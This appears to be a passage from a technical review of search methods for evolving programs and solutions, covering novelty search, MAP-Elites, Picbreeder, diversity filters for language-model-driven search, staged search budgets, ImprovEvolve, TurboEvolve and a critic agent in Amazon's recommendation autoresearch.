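To deal with deceptive problems, Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, presented novelty search, which ignores the score and favours candidates that behave differently from earlier ones. For each candidate, it finds the k most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of past discoveries. If their distances from the candidate are d₁ to d_k, then

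novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k) / k.

One test of novelty search used a simulated robot in a maze. A small neural network steered the robot, and evolution started from very simple networks and gradually enlarged them. The ordinary score was how close the robot finished to the goal. Novelty search defined a robot's behaviour as the place where it stopped, and measured the difference between two behaviours as the squared distance between those places.

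Suppose many robots have stopped in a dead end near the goal, all within one unit of each other. Another robot that stops among them has a novelty of at most 1. A robot that stops in an empty corridor, 10 units from any earlier one, has a novelty of at least 100, even if it is further from the goal. Novelty search therefore favours the robot in the corridor, whereas the ordinary score favours the one in the dead end. Once robots have filled the corridor, only those that go beyond it have high novelty.

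| Maze | Novelty search | Search by score | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Solved in 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

In the enclosed mazes, every method had the same settings and up to 250,000 evaluations. On the hard maze, where robots must first explore places far from the goal, choosing parents by score worked no better than choosing them at random. Novelty search needs extra computation to compare each candidate with the archive, but limiting the archive to 250 behaviours did not worsen its results.

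Removing two walls from the maze nearly defeated novelty search, because a robot could always reach a new place by wandering across the empty space outside. Programs can be new but useless in even more ways, so rewarding novelty alone is unlikely to work well on them.

Novelty search also depends on how people define behaviour. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, the search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs, because robots in different corridors could have the same description. A crude measure could still work if it distinguished distant places. When they divided the maze into 16 squares, the search was about three times slower but still nearly always succeeded.

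Every run began with simple networks, so the experiment doesn't test whether the search can recover from a human seed. Novelty search moves away from everything it has already tried, so in principle it should depend little on its seed, but it would also move away from a good one.

MAP-Elites, which AlphaEvolve uses to keep the best program in each category, is a compromise between novelty and score. Mouret and Clune introduced it in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015), though they cautioned that their performance data were preliminary. The stored solutions can supply starting points for a later search if the original solution stops working. The method protects an unusual solution only if it differs in one of the features that define the categories. If the only feature is length, two programs of equal length compete even if they use different algorithms, and the search may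 lose the more promising one. Some low-scoring solutions also become parents, which uses part of the search budget.

### Images that nobody was aiming for

Visitors to the website Picbreeder evolved images by choosing the ones they liked, with no overall score. Each image came from a small network that calculated the brightness of every point from its position. The site produced mutated versions of the chosen images, and visitors chose again. They could also publish an image for others to continue from. One line of images passed through shapes resembling a crescent, a doughnut and a dish before it became a skull after 74 generations.

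In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) tried to recreate six Picbreeder images with a score-driven search. They used the same kind of network and mutation code as Picbreeder, and scored each candidate by its similarity to the target image. Each run had 150 candidates per generation, compared with Picbreeder's 15, and lasted up to 30,000 generations.

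| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 |

The early ancestors of the eye look nothing like an eye, so a search that rewards similarity to an eye discards them. A more accurate measure of similarity would discard them even more reliably. On the two easiest targets, the successful runs produced networks with about three times as many functions as the originals, because the search had matched the picture piece by piece.

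The comparison is less damaging to score-driven search than it looks. Nobody was looking for the skull before it appeared, and Woolley and Stanley themselves say that evolving it again from scratch would be virtually impossible even for a person. Picbreeder was good at producing something interesting, but someone who wants a faster sorting program needs that particular result. Picbreeder's visitors also judged which images were interesting, and an automated search would have to get that judgment from somewhere else. The time they spent makes an equal-budget comparison impossible. Picbreeder did avoid depending on a single seed, since any published image could become one.

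### Why more variety often fails to help language models

Searches that use language models lose diversity quickly. In most of the mutation chains that Gurkan and colleagues ran, few new programs appeared after the first 50 to 100 steps. They suggest that some systems may need explicit ways to maintain diversity.

Sakarvadia and colleagues tested several ways to help a search leave its starting point. They combined four ways of prompting a model with three ways of choosing parents to make 12 search loops, and ran them on five tasks, including circle packing and the travelling salesman problem. Each loop stored up to 15 solutions and had a fixed budget of 150,000 to two million tokens, depending on the task.

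They then added five versions of a filter that rejects repetitive solutions. The simplest rejected exact copies. The others rejected solutions whose embeddings were too similar to a stored one, and some of these also let a language model overrule a rejection if the difference was meaningful. Across the 25 combinations of filter and task, the average score was higher than without a filter in one case, the same in five and lower in 19. Many of the differences are within the margin of error, but there is no sign of a general benefit.

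Some of these tests were weak because the filters hardly changed the solutions. On the travelling salesman task, they raised average diversity only from 0.095 to 0.100. On Can't Be Late, the job-scheduling task, they tripled it from 0.02 to 0.06, but four of the five filters still lowered the score.

Novelty search succeeded in the hard maze because the score was misleading. In Sakarvadia and colleagues' tasks, runs whose first 15 solutions scored well tended to finish well, so early scores were informative. Exploring lower-scoring alternatives is less useful when the score points in roughly the right direction.

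Novelty search compared what the robots did, whereas the filters compared the text of the solutions, and two programs can look different but do the same thing. The filtered loops removed copies, but they still favoured high-scoring parents and did not reward new behaviour.

The searches also had very different budgets. Successful runs of novelty search in the hard maze needed about 35,000 evaluations on average. Oved and colleagues measured 16,000 to 39,000 tokens per program on other tasks. At that rate, a million tokens would cover about 26 to 63 programs, so the search could explore few indirect routes to a better solution.

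### Spending the first part of the budget on breadth

Since good early solutions predicted good final ones, Sakarvadia and colleagues tried to improve the early solutions directly:

1. The language model makes many separate attempts to improve the seed, without seeing the results of the others.
2. This stage ends when the best score levels off. On the travelling salesman task, for example, it ends if the best tour hasn't become at least 30 units shorter over a tenth of the budget.
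3. The 15 best solutions, excluding near-copies, become the starting population of an ordinary search loop, which uses the rest of the budget.

Averaged over the 12 loops, this staged approach did better than using the whole budget on either separate attempts or the ordinary loop. The researchers also tried it on three published systems, ShinkaEvolve, OpenEvolve and optimize_anything, passing on only the best solution from the first stage. Final scores rose by 2 to 21% with the same total budget.

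The gains may be smaller on a new task, because the researchers chose the rule for ending the first stage after seeing how scores levelled off on these same tasks. The same settings usually worked with other language models, but someone with an unfamiliar problem would have to guess them.

This remedy gives the second stage a better seed, but the search still depends on the original one. Every solution in the first stage is an edit of the same program, so a flaw that all the edits share will pass into the second stage. Fork-and-flush also begins with several short attempts, but each starts from an empty workspace.

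Searching broadly can also protect against an unlucky run. In *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*, Xing, He and colleagues (2026) ran the same search ten times from the same initial program on each of three geometry problems, with 512 model calls per run. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the runs reliably reached high scores on circle packing, but several got stuck at low scores on the other two problems. The researchers suggest that each problem has one good family of algorithms, which the model proposes more often on some problems than on others. A run that misses this family may use its remaining model calls to refine a worse algorithm.

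If each run has a 20% chance of finding the good family of solutions early, the chance that at least one of ten independent runs does so is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. But dividing a budget of 512 calls equally would leave each run with only about 51. Xing and colleagues therefore gave more calls to the runs that scored well, while still occasionally trying the others. With the same total budget, this raised the average score by 12.3% over the best existing island method, across eight combinations of model and problem.

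One problem is to place 11 points so that no three form a very small triangle. On a scale where 1 matches the best published result, the new method averaged 0.874 on this problem, ShinkaEvolve averaged 0.738, and a single greedy search averaged 0.678. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, so stronger ones may get stuck less often. The method reduces the role of luck, but it doesn't protect against a bad starting program because all ten runs start from the same one.

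### Evolving the jump as well as the climb

Another approach is to make the search better at leaving a local optimum. Most program-evolution systems ask a language model for a program that produces a finished solution. Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2026), in *ImprovEvolve*, ask for three functions instead. One creates a starting solution, one improves a solution, and one disturbs a solution by an adjustable amount. A fixed procedure written by people combines them through basin hopping:

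1. It creates several starting solutions, typically ten, improves each of them, and keeps the best.
2. It disturbs that solution strongly, improves the result, and keeps it if it is at least as good as before.
3. It repeats this with weaker and weaker disturbances, then returns to strong ones.

In one example, the goal was to pack 17 equal hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon. After improvement, the best starting solution had an outer hexagon with sides of 4.619. A disturbance of strength 316 scattered the pieces so widely that the outer hexagon needed sides of 54.5, and the improvement function shrank them back to 4.619. After a disturbance of strength 56, the same function reached a new arrangement with sides of 4.6136. Weaker disturbances didn't improve it further.

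The gain is only about 0.1%, but it set a record, and none of the starting solutions had led to that arrangement. The record also needed an expert to replace the program's numerical optimizer and loosen some of its limits. The unedited program stopped at 4.6188.

Kravatskiy and colleagues compared their method, ImprovEvolve, with GigaEvo, which evolves whole programs, using the same evolutionary settings and time limits. In three runs each on the 11-hexagon problem, ImprovEvolve's average side was shorter, at 3.9261 compared with 3.9309 for GigaEvo. A run took about 10 hours on one machine, and about 40 hours on a harder problem. Part of ImprovEvolve's advantage comes from people having chosen basin hopping in advance.

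Further tests on 11 hexagons varied the starting solutions and the number of rounds of disturbance:

| Starting solutions | Rounds | Best side (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 3.9282 |
| 1 | 100 | 3.9269 |
| 100 | 5 | 3.9245 |
| 100, from an altered starting function | 100 | 3.9310 |

Combining many starts with a few rounds worked best. In the last row, the starting function came from a version of the program that Gemini 3 Pro had edited. The edit changed the orientation of the lattice in the starting arrangements, which the researchers say suppressed useful random variety. Even with 20 times as many rounds, the search finished worse than it had from the original starts. These are single best results, but they suggest that the starting point still mattered with basin hopping.

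The improvement function accepts any solution, so people can give it a published one. The researchers tried this on arrangements of points on a sphere, where the aim is to keep every pair as far apart as possible. Their strongest version improved 53 of 90 best-known arrangements from a catalogue. Given the same arrangement of 296 points, the basic version barely moved the points and improved the measure by 0.05%, while the strongest version moved many of them to different regions and improved it by 2.4%. Since the starting arrangement was the same, the functions determined how far the search moved.

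A better seed still helped on a problem about how strongly a function can overlap with shifted copies of itself. From its own starting points, ImprovEvolve reached a best score of 0.9512, below AlphaEvolve's 0.9610. A version with human edits started from AlphaEvolve's solution and reached 0.9626 after 15 rounds of disturbance and improvement. The edits also allowed a much more detailed function, so the gain can't be attributed to the seed alone.

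### Spreading different seeds over islands

*TurboEvolve* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) starts its islands from a pool of programs left over from earlier runs, rather than starting every island from the same program. It groups the programs by code similarity and gives each island one group. It then replaces up to 30% of each group with strong programs from other groups, while protecting the group's own top 10%.

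The researchers tested grouping on the uncertainty inequality by comparing it with random division of the pool. Both methods used the same pool, so better seeds could not explain a difference between them, as they might have in the LLM-SQL experiment with varied seeds. With the full pool, the methods performed almost equally well. After the researchers removed the top 20% of the programs, grouping with some sharing led to a better final result than random division.

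A strong program in the pool seems to leave less room for improvement, so how the seeds are spread matters mainly when the pool has no such program. Spreading the seeds makes the search less dependent on any one of them, but the search still depends on the pool. The evidence comes from a single problem, and filling the pool requires earlier runs.

TurboEvolve's main results come from cold starts and use a different remedy. It requests several distinct programs in one reply, so the earlier ones are in the model's context when it writes the next. Yang and colleagues compared this method with separate requests that used the same context, testing both on the uncertainty inequality. With about 800 programs each, requesting several programs per reply gave an average bound of 0.3306, and separate requests gave 0.3474 (lower is better).

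On circle packing, 33% of replies with seven programs contained an improvement, while the first program was an improvement in 9% of them. The last programs in a reply tended to differ more from their parent, but their improvements were smaller than those of the first programs. For the same number of programs, the full TurboEvolve method cut the cost of model calls by 71% compared with OpenEvolve, the system it builds on. Variety may have helped here because TurboEvolve lowers the cost of generating different programs, whereas Sakarvadia and colleagues' filters discarded programs that had already been paid for.

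### Advice from outside the loop

Another model or a person can also redirect a search. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks of autoresearch on Amazon's book recommendations. In one system, an agent rewrote a training script, and each experiment took 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs. The score was recall, which here means how often the six books most similar to a customer's purchase included their next one.

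A second agent, the critic, intervened only when recall had improved by less than 8% over five experiments. It wrote a few sentences suggesting a different area to explore, and left the code to the first agent. The best results at each stage were:

| Set-up | Best recall |
|---|---|
| Hand-tuned baseline, after four engineer-weeks | 3.79% |
| One agent, changing only settings and architecture | 3.73% |
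| One agent, rewriting the whole script | 4.17% |
| With another agent that fixes bugs before each experiment | 5.48% |
| With the critic as well | 6.90% |

After the first agent had spent several experiments recombining the same compressed data, the critic said the problem was the input and suggested describing each book by the other books people bought with it. Recall rose from 5.48% to 5.98% within three experiments, the largest gain the researchers attribute to a single piece of advice. Later experiments built on the new input and reached 6.90%.

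This is weak evidence for the critic because Chandran and colleagues didn't run the set-ups side by side on equal budgets. Each stage continued from the last, so the final one also benefited from the earlier experiments, as the researchers acknowledge. The 6.90% is also the model's best result from 11 test dates, and its average was 6.18%. The critic's model calls probably cost little compared with the training, but a fair test would give the agent without a critic the same number of experiments.

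Amazon's critic waited until progress had stalled and then named a specific alternative. This advice changed the direction of the search without replacing its seed, but the researchers didn't test whether it would work as well from another script. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, telling agents to choose a different approach didn't measurably help. Amazon's approach may be more useful, though neither study compared the two.

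Outside advice can also make results worse. In Amazon's second system, which sorts books into groups, people gave the agent new directions between runs. By itself, the agent had raised a score for the similarity of books within each group from 0.348 to 0.691. After people told it to use only the books' content, the best score fell to 0.633, partly because of a new requirement about genres. Adding data on customers' behaviour then raised it to 0.735.

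Chandran and colleagues conclude that major changes of direction require outside help, but one of their results is an exception. During an unrelated experiment in the first system, the agent found that about 83% of the books had no purchase data and so could never be recommended. It designed a way to place them using their text, which extended coverage to every book. Nobody asked for this. It didn't raise recall, so a loop that kept only higher-scoring edits would have discarded it. The agent could find the gap only because its instructions included statistics about the data.
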